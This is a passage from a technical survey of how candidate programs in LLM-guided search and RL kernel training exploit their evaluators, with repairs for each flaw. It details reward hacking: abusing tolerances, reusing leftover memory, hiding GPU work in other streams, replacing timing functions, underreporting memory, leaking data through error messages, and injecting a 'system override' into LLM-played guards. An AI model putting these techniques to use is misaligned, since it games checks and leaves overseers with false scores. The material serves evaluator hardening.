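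A network split into two equal groups, with links only between the groups, has ρ = 1/2 and no triangles. With three equal groups, ρ = 2/3 and the share of triangles is 2/9. The straight line between these two points gives a triangle share of 0.111 at ρ = 7/12, but the proven minimum there is about 0.119. The true curve bulges above the line between such points, so a candidate could reduce its area by placing its networks where the lines cut off the most area from the bulges. AlphaEvolve found this arrangement although the prompt asked only for 100 lists of numbers and didn't name the problem. The team noticed when the area became smaller than the area under the proven optimal curve, which they would not have had for an open problem.

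To fix the evaluator, they used the fact that the minimum share of triangles never falls as ρ grows, and rises at most three times as fast as ρ. The new evaluator drew a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to the right, then measured the area below all these lines. With the same two networks, the value at ρ = 7/12 is 0.222. This is much too high, but the error now worsens the candidate's score, and the candidate can reduce it only by supplying more networks. With this evaluator, the search converged to the correct curve.

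### Tolerances and penalties

Computers normally store decimal numbers to about 16 digits, so two circles that touch exactly may appear to overlap slightly. Designers therefore tend to allow a small overlap. In the task of packing 26 circles, even an allowance of 0.000001 lets every radius grow by half that amount, which adds 26 × 0.0000005 = 0.000013 to the sum of the radii.

This is enough to change a claimed record in the fifth decimal place. Georgiev and colleagues cite a discussion on OpenEvolve's GitHub page that reports a sum of 2.635977. The best Vesper run without an exploit check scored 2.63599, about 0.000013 more. Both packings may be valid, but nobody can rank them by score without knowing each evaluator's tolerance. Georgiev and colleagues add that further gains on this problem depend largely on the computing power used, so new claims are likely to differ by similarly small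 amounts.

*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) used a checker that had no tolerance and shared no code with the program that produced the packing. The checker recomputed the sum of the radii and shrank the circles slightly to remove rounding artefacts. For 26 and 32 circles, the search matched or came within 0.000001 of the previous records but did not beat them. It did beat ten records for between 101 and 114 circles, by 2.4% to 5.4%, and Packomania, a public database of packings, accepted the results. A tolerance of 0.000001 could not explain gains of that size. However, the gains are weak evidence that the search works, because the seed program beat all ten records before the language model changed anything.

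For this gap, the zero tolerance matters more than the separate code, which Sander says prevents the model from gaming the evaluation. A separate checker with a generous tolerance would still accept overlapping circles.

Shrinking works because the packing conditions are inequalities. If no condition fails by more than ε, reducing every radius by ε makes the packing valid and lowers the score by 26ε, or 0.000026 in this example. The evaluator can score the smaller packing so that overlaps never add to the score.

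Approximate solutions are harder to repair when the constraints are equations. A spherical design is a set of points on a sphere over which every polynomial up to a certain degree has exactly the same average as over the whole sphere. Georgiev and colleagues accepted a set if its total error was below 10^−8, and found several sets that improve on published bounds, including one of 198 points for degree 19. The total error is a sum of squares, so an individual term can be off by almost 10^−4 before squaring. They describe the sets as high-precision candidates and leave for future work a proof that exact designs exist nearby.

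Rounding can also hide a violation. In one problem, a function scores better the earlier its last sign change occurs. Many of the functions had double roots, where the graph touches zero without crossing it. If the graph instead dips below zero by less than the rounding error, the evaluator may miss the sign change, and the function's true score may be much worse. The team compared a fast, "leaky" evaluator based on ordinary computer arithmetic with a slower one that used exact fractions. For a related problem on packing spheres, they had to use exact fractions and extra digits.

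Other candidates can exploit nearly degenerate shapes. One task was to arrange seven infinitely long cylinders of equal width so that each touches all the others. Two almost parallel cylinders may meet only very far away, where the calculation is inaccurate, so the team required all contacts to lie inside a cube of side 100. Another task was to find a convex polygon in which every corner is equidistant from four others. Corners that nearly coincide are almost the same distance from a corner far away. To discourage this, the team divided the error by the square of the shortest side, so making that side ten times shorter multiplied the same error by 100. Such guards can also exclude valid answers, such as cylinders that really touch but do so outside the cube.

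Some evaluators deduct points for a violation instead of rejecting the candidate, because a gradual penalty can guide the search towards valid answers. The penalty must then be larger than anything the candidate could gain from the violation. Georgiev and colleagues did this in a problem about choosing numbers from 1 to N so that no pair breaks a certain rule. They scored each set by the share of numbers chosen minus the number of pairs that broke the rule. The share cannot exceed 1, so a single bad pair brings the score to zero or below, and every positive score belongs to a valid set.

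Overlapping area would be a poor penalty for circles, although it is the natural choice. When two circles of radius 0.1 overlap to a depth of 0.000001, the shared area is only about 4 × 10^−10. In the packing example, the total penalty for even 80 such overlaps would be about 400 times smaller than the 0.000013 gained from the larger radii. A bigger multiplier would not fix this, because the area shrinks faster than the depth and a small enough overlap would still raise the score. A penalty proportional to the depth, with a large enough multiplier, avoids this.

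An LLM can also write a candidate around a tolerance that appears in its prompt. For a puzzle about stacking blocks over the edge of a table, the team gave AlphaEvolve the scoring function, including the tolerance. The resulting program moved the whole stack back by twice the tolerance to pass a strict test. It did not exploit another, more lenient test, which would have allowed a stack of 100 blocks to reach about four tolerances further. Knowing the tolerance therefore does not always lead to an exploit, at least when the correct solution is as well known as this one.

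### Limits that the evaluator leaves to the candidate

A resource limit is easy to overlook when the score measures only performance. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* searched for token-discarding rules using a score that weighted accuracy on a small test at 25% and accuracy on a second test at 75%. The score did not measure memory, so the trade-off between accuracy and memory depended entirely on each candidate keeping the permitted number of tokens, k.

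The mutation that removed the cut to k tokens scored artificially high because it kept every token. A rule that does discard data can hardly beat a model that has lost none, so when a rule appears to discard most of the data with almost no drop in score, it is worth checking how much it actually discards.

The researchers attributed the incident to a missing condition in the evaluator and did not abandon the search. A rule that selects individual tokens must now return exactly k different positions, all within the text. The evaluator labels any other output invalid instead of giving it a low score, which separates broken rules from valid rules that perform poorly.

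Some rules keep whole blocks of 20 tokens, so they cannot always keep exactly k tokens. For a text of 4,096 tokens, discarding 88% leaves k = 491, but whole blocks give 480 or 500. For these rules, the evaluator requires at least one position, no invalid or repeated positions, and the same number of positions for every text processed together. The code that selects blocks determines that number. Taken literally, these conditions would also accept a rule that returned all 4,096 positions, so they are safe only if the candidate cannot change the block selection. An upper limit of k + 19 would allow rounding up to a whole block without relying on the candidate being unable to change that code.

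Other evaluators rely on the candidate to report how much of a resource it uses. In *VULCAN*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027) had Claude Opus 4.5 write fifty cache eviction rules, which decide what to remove when a cache is full. The rules were written in a loop similar to FunSearch and tested in the simulator libCacheSim. A rule may store extra data about each object, such as how often it has been used. The rule reports the size of this data to the simulator, which counts it against the cache's capacity, but nothing checked whether the reported size was correct.

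The researchers inspected the rules by hand and found that all fifty underreported their memory use. Some reported 16 bytes per object but used up to 40. The simulator therefore admitted more objects than the cache could hold, which raised the share of requests the cache could answer. The evaluator scored the rules 3% to 5.1% better than FIFO, a policy that removes the oldest object first.

The unfair advantage depends on object size. A rule that leaves 24 of its 40 bytes per object unreported can fit (s + 40)/(s + 16) times as many objects of s bytes as one that reports them all. That is 0.6% more objects at 4,096 bytes each, but 21% more at 100 bytes. Dwivedula and colleagues attribute the measured improvement only partly to the false reports, and after they corrected these by hand, the best rule still beat FIFO by 1.2% to 13.66%. This range is hard to reconcile with the lower range measured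 before the correction. The paper also states in one place that all fifty rules had the fault and in another that several did. It is therefore better evidence that the gap existed than of how much the gap contributed to the improvement.

All fifty rules shared the fault, so comparing them with one another could not have exposed it. The scores did not look suspicious either, since a few per cent is about what one might hope for from a better rule. A single model wrote all the rules, and its prompts included earlier high-scoring rules, so the fifty are not independent discoveries of the same exploit.

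The researchers then replaced the single model responses with a coding agent, which produced ten more rules. None used the false-report loophole, but several, including the best, overwrote data that the simulator lets rules read but not change. Overwriting that data is closer to interfering with execution than to exploiting a gap in the output checks. The second-best rule had a memory fault in a removal function, but this was an ordinary bug that could not have raised the score, because the evaluator never called that function.

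In Vulcan, the framework the team built in response, trusted code keeps all the data about each object and the language model writes only the decision function, so the candidate no longer has to report its own memory use. But restricting candidates too far can make a search pointless. In an earlier trial, the generated rule could only choose among eight objects preselected by LRU, a standard policy. The rules caused no violations, but the best one improved on FIFO by 0.05% to 7.76%, almost the same as LRU alone (0.04% to 7.53%).

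### Language models inside the evaluation

Georgiev and colleagues also let AlphaEvolve write programs that call language models. These experiments relied on the untested assumption that the models would follow their instructions. In one game, a program had to identify hidden mathematical functions and earned 1,000 units of play money for each correct answer. It could pay 1 unit for the function's value at a point, or 10 to ask a simple question of an "oracle", a language model that knew the function. Testing one program on about a hundred functions took hundreds of calls, so the team could afford only a very cheap model as the oracle.

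The oracle had instructions never to reveal the full function. But some questions led it to write out the formula while explaining its answer, for example when it discussed whether 1/(x+6) was periodic. Programs that triggered this mistake scored well, and eventually the top programs were the ones that triggered it fastest. The team then accepted only "yes" or "no" from the oracle and counted any other reply as "yes". The oracle could no longer print the formula, but it still often answered wrongly, so a program that used it as intended had to work with unreliable answers.

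In a second experiment, the evaluator gave a correct solution too low a score. Three guards stand in front of doors that hide $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third is truthful only when asked about the prize behind Door A. A program can ask two yes/no questions before opening a door. Cheap language models played the guards in all 36 arrangements, and the score was the average prize. Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found questions that guarantee $110 if the guards obey their rules. The program averaged only $83, because the models often failed on nested questions about what a guard would say if asked something else.

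Clearer wording of the same questions raised the average to $94. Later programs used prompt injection, which is adding text that makes a model abandon its instructions. One asked a guard to give the truthful guard's answer and earned $98, and another announced a "system override" and earned the full $110. The override would fail with guards who kept to their rules, because the liar would still lie. The evaluator therefore scored a strategy that does not solve the puzzle higher than one that does. The first strategy's $83 score was enough to reveal the fault, because logically the strategy should have won $110 every time.

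## Programs that interfere with execution or timing

When candidates are scored on speed, the evaluator has to time them while they run, usually on the same machine as the evaluator and often in the same process. A candidate can then distort the measurement even if its output is correct. Most of the evidence for this comes from GPU kernels, small programs that do the heavy arithmetic of AI models on graphics processors.

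### How an evaluator checks and times a kernel

Each task in KernelBench, the benchmark used in much of this work, is reference code in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. A candidate must compute the same result faster, usually with a kernel written in CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs. The evaluator runs the reference and the candidate on the same random inputs and compares the outputs number by number. It allows small differences because adding numbers in a different order can change the last digits. If the outputs agree, the score is the speedup, the reference's running time divided by the candidate's.

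Timing a GPU is awkward because the main processor adds work to a queue, called a stream, and carries on without waiting for the GPU to finish. The evaluator therefore places one marker in the stream before the candidate's work and another after it. The GPU records the time when it reaches each marker, and the difference between the two times is the running time.

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful version of this procedure for NVIDIA's benchmark of 235 kernel tasks. The evaluator makes 10 warm-up runs and 50 timed runs, and repeats the whole measurement three times. It clears the GPU's cache before every timed run and fixes the chip's clock frequency.

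These precautions reduce noise, but they don't ensure that the candidate wrote the output itself, recomputed it on every run, finished between the two markers and didn't alter the timer. Kernels have violated each of these conditions.

### Answers left in memory

PyTorch keeps memory that a program has released and reuses it for later requests without erasing the old contents. If the evaluator runs the reference first and then releases the memory that held the result, a candidate that reserves a block of the same size for its output may receive that same block, with the correct answer already in it. A kernel that writes nothing would then pass the check in almost no time. This can start with a mistake, because a kernel that accidentally skips half of its output looks correct and runs faster.

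Running the candidate before the reference helps because the correct answer is not yet in memory, unless an earlier test used the same inputs or the candidate itself produced the answer in a previous run. The evaluator can also fill memory before each run with a value that fails every comparison. This is more thorough, but the evaluator must overwrite the block that the candidate will receive, and PyTorch determines which one it receives.

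The evaluator can also compute the reference outputs in another process. Lin and colleagues do this and then send the outputs to the process that runs the candidate. If the reference outputs arrive before the candidate has finished, the candidate can again access the correct answers. Sending the candidate's output to another process for comparison would avoid this but would require copying more data.

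Copying the reference code is a simpler way to avoid the work. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, to train *Kevin*. They found reward hacking "prevalent" and give such copying as an example. Under their scoring rule, a correct program scores 0.3 plus its speedup, so a copy of the reference scores about 1.3, whereas a genuine kernel that takes twice as long as the reference scores only 0.8. They added strict rules on the code's form, such as requiring the solution to consist of CUDA. Such a rule catches a copied reference but not a CUDA kernel that relies on leftover memory.

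### The AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known case of a memory exploit comes from Sakana AI, a Japanese company. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 20 February 2025) presented a system that translates PyTorch code into CUDA and then speeds it up by LLM-guided program search. The system generates four candidates at a time and shows the models up to five earlier correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest.

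The company claimed that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch. Lange and colleagues' project page lists speedups of up to 381 times for one operation and 147 times for another, but the median speedup over all 250 KernelBench tasks was only 1.34 times.

Sakana already knew that its search could produce programs that passed evaluation by unintended routes. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reports that the company had thrown out some early results because the system reused output from an earlier PyTorch run. The team also tested its top kernels on a range of inputs and looked for exploitative code.

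Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reported that a Twitter user examined some of Sakana's published kernels and found that they could avoid the correctness check. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* reports that another user measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speedup. It also quotes Lucas Beyer of OpenAI, who said Sakana should have been suspicious when two runs of its benchmark gave "wildly different results".

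By 24 February, Sakana had confirmed the problem and apologised. In a statement that Halfacree reprints, the company attributed the false results to a memory exploit in the evaluation code and said the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company said it had made the evaluator more robust and would revise the paper.

The revised report credits the user @main_horse with discovering the exploit and says that it worked "in a small percentage of cases". It gives the same median speedup as the project page. The headline claims depended on extreme values, but a few wrong extreme values hardly change a median, so the matching medians do not show whether Sakana had removed the false results.

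### What the fall from 3.13 to 1.49 measures

Seven months later, the company published a new benchmark, robust-kbench, and a new search system. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, first ran the new system on the 200 simpler KernelBench tasks and obtained an average speedup of 3.13. When they excluded tasks they considered contaminated, the average fell to 1.49.

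These figures come from a different system than the one that produced Sakana's original gains, so they don't measure the share of those gains that came from cheating. Most of the excluded tasks also had nothing to do with memory or timing. Of the 88 tasks the researchers list as contaminated, they excluded 62 only because a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, judged the reference code inefficient. The other 26 had outputs that were very small, very uniform or almost independent of the input, which makes a wrong kernel hard to detect.

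One of the inefficient references multiplies a diagonal matrix by another matrix by building the full diagonal matrix, mostly zeros, and performing every multiplication. A kernel that instead multiplies each row by its diagonal entry was 51 times faster. Lange and colleagues list this kernel among their "cheating" kernels, although it computes the right answer for every input. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat a 64-fold speedup from essentially the same shortcut as genuine. The kernel does what the task asks, so the fault lies in measuring speedup against a wasteful reference.

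A second example reached a speedup of 124. The reference performs a long calculation, averages the result down to a single number, and applies softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares adding up to 1. With only one number in the list, its share is always 1. The kernel contains code for the long calculation but ignores its result and uses 1. Testing on random inputs cannot expose this, because the output is correct for every input. A speedup of 124 adds about 0.6 to an average over 200 tasks, so a handful of such kernels can account for much of the fall.

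The robust-kbench evaluator tests each kernel with several input sizes and starting states, and times it in more than one way. Many of its tasks also include computing the gradients used in training. The new search reached speedups of up to 2.5 times on these tasks, but some kernels lost their advantage on input sizes that the search had not used, so the wider tests did not remove overfitting in speed.

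### Stored answers

Timed runs usually repeat the same calculation, so a candidate can compute the answer once, store it and return it every time. Li and colleagues found kernels that labelled each stored answer with the memory address of the input. When a new input had the same address, the kernel returned the old answer, which was wrong but in a few cases close enough to pass.

Lin and colleagues copy the inputs before each timed run and shift the copies by 256 bytes, so an address never identifies a previous input. But the copies hold the same values, so a kernel could still recognise an input by its contents. To prevent this, the evaluator can use new values for each timed run and check the output of some of those runs, chosen at random, though it then has to prepare many more inputs and reference outputs. Even with these checks, a stored answer can pass on tasks whose output barely depends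 on the input.

A stored answer can also arise from a programming error. Lin and colleagues describe a submission that used a CUDA graph, a recording of GPU work that a program can replay with little overhead. PyTorch was recording one stream, but the submission launched its kernel on another, so the kernel ran once and wrote the correct result to the output while the recording stayed empty. Each timed replay then did nothing and left that result in memory. Forgetting to pass on the right stream is an easy mistake, so the case is weak evidence of intent, although they call it sophisticated. Erasing the output before each replay and checking it afterwards would expose the empty recording.

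### Work outside the timed interval

A GPU can process several streams at once, but KernelBench puts both of its timing markers in the main stream. If a candidate runs a 5-millisecond kernel in a second stream, the main stream has nothing to do between the markers, and the evaluator records almost no time. The evaluator waits for the whole GPU to finish before comparing outputs, so the result it checks is complete and correct.

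Li and colleagues discovered this loophole while training a model by reinforcement learning to write faster kernels. In their initial implementation, 82 of 250 generated programs (32.8%) used it, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold. Li and colleagues test each program on 1,000 random inputs, compared with five in earlier work, but more correctness tests would not have exposed the loophole because the output was right every time.

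The repair makes the main stream wait for the candidate's other streams before it reaches the second timing marker. This works only for streams the evaluator has identified. Waiting for the whole GPU covers every stream, but only the work already queued, so a background CPU thread could still add work after the second marker.

Lin and colleagues therefore count active threads and forbid additional streams. The ban also excludes some legitimate programs that run independent steps in parallel to save time. They accept this because they expect large-language-model kernels to gain little from this parallelism.

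A program can also postpone the work by returning a placeholder that looks like an output but performs the calculation only when the evaluator compares it with the reference, after the timer has stopped. GitHub users found this exploit in CUDA-L1. Li and colleagues now require an ordinary PyTorch output with allocated memory before timing ends. That rule excludes an empty placeholder but would accept an ordinary output that another stream is still filling, so the evaluator also needs to wait for unfinished work before stopping the timer.

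A simpler design would stop the clock only after the evaluator had copied the output to its own memory. The copy cannot be correct until the calculation is complete, wherever that calculation runs. But every measurement would then include the copying time, which matters for a kernel that runs in a few hundredths of a millisecond.

Li and colleagues also remeasure any speedup that exceeds 3 or is more than twice the previous best. They use a second GPU of the same type and accept the speedup only if the two results differ by less than 10%. This guards against a temporary disturbance in one machine, but a program that hides its work in another stream would get the same false score on both GPUs.

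### Altered timers

Python code can replace functions in other parts of a program while it is running. A candidate that runs in the same process as the evaluator can therefore replace the function that reports elapsed time with one that returns a smaller number. Lin and colleagues detected 134 submissions that altered timing functions this way.

One evaluator compares the memory addresses of critical functions before and after the candidate runs. If an address has changed, the function was replaced. This check can miss a candidate that restores the original function before the second comparison, or one that alters something the timing function depends on without replacing the function itself.

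A candidate program can't tamper with timing code that runs in a separate process, as long as the operating system prevents the candidate from modifying that process. Lin and colleagues run each submission in its own process, which stops it from affecting later submissions. The timing code seems to run in the same process as the submission, since they also need to check the timing code for tampering.

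An outside timer's measurements include the delay of sending messages between processes. If each exchange takes 0.1 milliseconds and the kernel takes 0.06, the delay would make up most of the measured time for a single run, but only about 0.2% for 1,000 runs timed together. But a long series of runs gives the candidate more opportunities to reuse a stored answer, so the evaluator still has to vary the inputs and check the outputs.

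### Reduced precision

GPUs calculate faster with numbers that use fewer bits. A candidate can convert 32-bit inputs to 16 bits, do the arithmetic, and convert the result back, so the output has the required type but fewer correct digits. A 32-bit number holds about seven decimal digits, and a 16-bit number holds about three.

Whether the evaluator detects rounding to 16 bits depends on the size of the output. Lange and colleagues use a tolerance of 0.00001 when they compare kernels with PyTorch. Rounding a value near 1 can change it by almost 0.0005, which far exceeds that tolerance. Near 0.01, the change is at most about 0.000004, which passes. This is one reason to exclude tasks whose outputs all lie between −0.01 and 0.01. Another is that, with a tolerance of 0.01, a kernel that returned only zeros would pass them.

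Lin and colleagues set a separate tolerance for each set of inputs. They run the reference repeatedly on random inputs, find the tolerance it needs, and add a 25% margin. A kernel with reduced precision can still pass if its errors on the tested inputs are small. Lin and colleagues allow this in some cases. Whether lower precision is legitimate depends on what the designer wants.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

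In SOL-ExecBench, several agents worked on each task in rounds and had access to the valid solutions from the previous round, a setup close to LLM-guided program search. The evaluator, which combined checks during execution with a language model that read the code, rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total.

| What the submission did | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated with reduced precision | 259 | 6.4% |
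| Altered timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Hid work in other streams | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returned stored output | 67 | 1.6% |
| Used a rarer exploit | 29 | 0.7% |

The last row is the remainder, assuming each submission appears under only one type. It includes programs that did work in background threads and programs that calculated correctly only until they had passed the check once.

These figures omit any exploit that both the runtime checks and the language model missed, and they may include legitimate code that the language model flagged by mistake. Some submissions contained precompiled machine code, which a reader of the source cannot inspect. The total also depends heavily on whether reduced precision is counted. Without that category, the rate would be 8.1%.

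SOL-ExecBench and CUDA-L1 differ most on hidden streams, the one exploit that both studies counted. Hidden streams appeared in 2.5% of submissions in SOL-ExecBench and in 32.8% of programs in CUDA-L1. The studies counted programs under different conditions, so this 13-fold difference does not measure how honest the agents were. Li and colleagues counted one program for each of 250 tasks, after training had rewarded the exploit with high scores, so the CUDA-L1 figure shows how far an exploit can spread when the evaluator rewards it. Lin and colleagues counted about 4,060 submissions, including early and unsuccessful ones. Their evaluator rejected the exploits it detected, so later agents could not build on them, and the researchers had already removed tasks on which a trial run of the agents had found loopholes. The SOL-ExecBench figure therefore shows how often agents produce an exploit that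 a stricter evaluator catches.

The 73.8% that the earlier ICLR study measured on KernelBench is different again, because it also includes honest kernels.

### Comparing speed with the hardware and the application

Some false speeds are physically impossible. For each task, Lin and colleagues estimate the shortest possible running time as

T = max(operations / operations per second, bytes moved / bytes per second).

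A GPU can calculate and move data at the same time, so the slower of the two sets a kernel's minimum runtime. In one example, a kernel has to move about 126 megabytes, which takes roughly 0.016 milliseconds at 8 terabytes per second. The arithmetic takes longer, at 0.06 milliseconds, so that is the minimum runtime. If an evaluator reports 0.005 milliseconds for this task, the kernel has probably skipped the work or interfered with the timing.

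Lin and colleagues treat a time below the limit as a reason for inspection, since the limit can be wrong. Their method uses the inputs' sizes but not their values, so it does not identify shortcuts that exploit repeated or structured data. The limit also misses modest exploits. If a legitimate kernel takes 0.3 milliseconds, an exploit's reported time could be 0.1 milliseconds and still be well above the limit.

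Measuring a kernel inside the application that needs it makes large false gains harder to achieve. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 31 tasks built from changes that developers made to real AI software, including PyTorch and vLLM, a system for running language models. The tasks use Triton, a Python-based language for GPU kernels. Each generated kernel replaces the original in the software. The evaluator then tests the kernel's output, the accuracy of a complete model and, where possible, the time the whole system takes.

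The models completed only 18.71% of the tasks on average and preserved model accuracy in 47.65% of cases. The average speedup of the whole system was about 1, meaning no gain. These results are much weaker than the speedups reported for isolated kernels, but exploits do not necessarily explain the difference, because the tasks are also different and harder. Huang and colleagues argue that timing the whole system makes flaws in the evaluation harder to exploit, because a faster time normally reflects a real improvement.

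If a kernel accounts for 5% of the system's running time, removing its work entirely makes the system only 1/0.95, or about 1.05, times as fast, so an exploit can no longer produce a speedup of 100. But a genuine kernel that runs twice as fast improves the total by only about 2.6%, which measurement noise can easily hide. The application also uses only some input sizes, and an accuracy test on a few models can miss small errors. If the timer runs in the same process as the application, a candidate can still alter it.

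## Checks that can run on every candidate

Many of these faults leave traces that a short program can look for. A search may produce thousands of candidates, so any check that runs on all of them has to be fast. It makes sense to run the fastest checks first, since comparing two files takes milliseconds and a full evaluation can take hours.

Google Cloud publishes guidance on such checks for AlphaEvolve users, who write and run their own evaluators. According to its *Quantify the optimization target*, AlphaEvolve only sends out programs and receives scores, so the customer is responsible for the evaluator's security. Its *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* divides evaluation into three stages: inspect the code without running it, test its correctness in an isolated environment, and then measure its performance.

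### Changes outside the editable region

AlphaEvolve should change only the editable region of a program, but Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* still advises users to check that the rest is unchanged. It suggests comparing either the text or the syntax tree, which represents the program's structure without spacing and comments.

In some systems, the markers around the editable region are only comments. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* reports that OpenEvolve rewrote a locked function and stopped discarding tokens. OpenEvolve applied edits anywhere in the file, and its default prompt did not mention the markers. The researchers propose a change of about ten lines that would reject any edit outside the editable region.

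*Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a study of AI-driven research on computer systems, found that letting the model rewrite whole files led to more exploits, and subtler ones, than limiting its edits. One generated program caught the error caused by an undefined memory limit and kept running, which bypassed the limit. The study recommends removing from the file any code that the search does not need.

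An evaluator can also copy the editable region into a clean version of the program, so that edits outside the region have no effect. *Progress over Points* (2025) describes a similar approach in a search for faster language-model training. The model may edit any line, but at run time the evaluator inserts its own data selection, sequence length and loss function. The search still lowered the record from 175.2 to 172.68 seconds.

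These checks don't stop code in the editable region from altering other parts of the program at runtime. Comparing files can also reject legitimate candidates, for instance when an improvement needs a new import at the top of the file. A text comparison rejects even a change in spacing.

### Forbidden operations

Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* recommends scanning each candidate's syntax tree before compilation for seven names: `sys`, `os`, `inspect`, `eval`, `exec`, `getattr` and `setattr`. These give Python code access to the interpreter, the operating system or the internals of other objects, or let it run text as code. The reference recommends a severe penalty, such as −100,000, for any candidate that contains one.

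The scan catches direct uses of these names before the code runs, but a list of forbidden names is never complete. An ordinary assignment can replace a function in another module without `setattr`, and NumPy, the standard numerical library, has its own functions for reading files.

A stricter check limits candidates to a list of permitted operations. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a search in which an LLM agent runs each island. In the later version of this search, the evaluator rejects candidates that import anything except NumPy and Python's `math` module, call functions that open files or execute code, or use names with double underscores, which can give access to Python's internals.

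Stricter rules reject more programs that solve the task as intended. A packing program that calls a SciPy optimiser would fail this scan. Taken literally, the double-underscore rule also excludes any class with an ordinary Python constructor, `__init__`. These rejections can narrow the search without anyone noticing, so it is worth recording the reason for each and reading a sample of the rejected programs.

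### Isolation and a locked evaluator

An isolated candidate runs in its own process or container, without access to the network, the evaluator's files or the stored answers. It receives inputs and returns outputs, so the evaluator can keep its timer and reference results out of the candidate's reach. Limits on time and memory stop endless loops, but they also reject legitimate programs that are slow or need a lot of memory. Google Cloud recommends a time limit of 30 minutes or less.

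The beginner example in Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve*, a circle-packing exercise, is less strict and uses "local exec() evaluation". Python's `exec()` runs code in the process that calls it, so the candidate can access the evaluator unless the designer separates the two. This setup is convenient for learning but poorly suited to a search whose results matter.

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured the effect of locking the evaluator, though in single coding agents rather than program search. Each agent ran on one of two small, older language models (TinyLlama or Qwen1.5-7B) and edited the code for one of three machine-learning tasks to improve the test score. In the locked condition, the score came from a clean copy of the evaluator outside the agent's workspace.

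Agents with no instruction to cheat tried to tamper with the evaluation in half of their runs. Locking the evaluation reduced successful tampering to zero, but this was almost guaranteed because the edited code no longer produced the score. The attempt rate is harder to interpret because any edit to the evaluation script counted as an attempt, whatever its purpose. Also, two types of agent each made half of the runs, so the reported rate of 0.5 for both models could mean that one type always edited the script and the other never did.

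The lock increased the median runtime by 25–31%. Full protection added about 2% with a control agent that changed nothing. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the extra evaluations and checks that active agents trigger. Runtime would probably increase little for a search that already runs its evaluator separately.

In another test, scripted attacks always tampered with the evaluator and read the test data. Locking the evaluator stopped all of the tampering but none of the reading. Blocking access to the test data stopped all of the reading but none of the tampering, so an evaluator needs both protections.

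A search can exploit the scoring rule even when the files are fully protected. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a search over the code that surrounds a coding agent. One version got a perfect score on 30 software-security tasks, where the original scored 46.7. The search could not rewrite the scorer or the tests, and the researchers attribute the false result to their rule for accepting new versions.

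Some searches need access to protected material. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), a model improves the code around another agent and may read the expected answers to find out why the agent failed. The model can write only to that code and its own workspace, which protects the scorer. It could still copy an answer into the code, so the researchers also audit whether protected information reached the agent.

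### Error messages that leak information

Isolation can also fail through the feedback given to the LLM. When a candidate crashes, many systems show the LLM the error message so it can fix the fault. The message may include the location of the evaluator's files, and a candidate can put any text it has computed into the message by raising its own error.

Peng and colleagues looked for such leaks in 90 runs on two tasks (packing items into bins and scheduling jobs) with hidden test cases. Their system had no operating-system sandbox, so it relied on rules and a later audit. Of 131 failed evaluations, 120 revealed where the evaluator was stored, but no candidate used this information.

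In two of the runs, however, programs returned computed values through failures. One program first tested whether its error messages came back. It then simulated about 150 packing rules on data it had generated and returned their ranking. The other returned its internal counters at the last call of the evaluation. The second case came closer to a leak, because the program was running on hidden test cases at the time. Neither program returned any hidden test data.

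In an earlier run on another task, candidates were supposed to find an equation for a population's growth without reading the training data. After an error message on one island revealed the evaluator's location, candidates there loaded the training file and returned fitted values in their own error messages. One of these values, the frequency of a repeating cycle in the growth rate, then reached the other two islands through migration.

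Peng and colleagues replaced the original runs of this configuration with new ones that restricted the feedback to the type of error and its location in the program, plus a message if the evaluator itself had rejected the candidate. In the new runs, 14 submissions again tried to extract values, and all failed. The audit covers only what the system recorded, so it cannot rule out leaks that left no trace in the code, outputs or saved reasoning.

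Google Cloud's architecture page recommends including raw logs and failure details in later prompts. Its API reference recommends shortening raw error messages, but the stated reason is to avoid triggering safety filters. Restricting feedback makes ordinary bugs harder to fix. A reasonable compromise is for the evaluator to send only its own fixed messages, such as "a circle leaves the square", and none of the candidate's text.

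### Plain data

In Python, an object can behave like a number but have its own rules for comparison. A candidate could use such objects to return "radii" that pass every geometric test. Google Cloud's list does not include a check for this, but an evaluator can convert every output to plain numbers before testing it.

Converting an unusual object can run the candidate's code, so the conversion should happen in the isolated process. That process should write its result as text, and the evaluator should parse the text into ordinary numbers. Python's pickle format is unsuitable because loading a pickle file can also run code. The evaluator should compute the sum of the radii itself instead of accepting a total from the candidate.

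Plain numbers can still let an invalid candidate pass. Floating-point arithmetic has a special value called NaN ("not a number") for undefined results, and NaN is neither greater than, less than, nor equal to anything. An evaluator that rejects circles if their overlap is greater than zero will therefore accept an overlap of NaN, while one that accepts circles only if their overlap is at most zero will reject it. Requiring every number to be finite removes the problem.

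Conversion can also make a correct answer invalid. Standard floating-point numbers can represent every whole number up to 2^53, about 9 × 10^15, but they round some larger ones and most fractions. A construction with larger coordinates may be valid as written but fail after conversion, so an exact problem needs a format that stores whole numbers and fractions without rounding.

### Required conditions

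The packing program that slightly enlarges every circle changes no locked code, needs no forbidden operation and returns 26 ordinary triples. Only checks of the geometric conditions can expose it, and only if they allow no tolerance.

*Let the Barbarians In* gives another example. The task was to balance the load across a language model's experts, the sub-networks that each handle part of the input. One program achieved a good balance by giving 97% of the experts zero weight. An evaluator could reject this program by requiring that every expert's actual load still counts.

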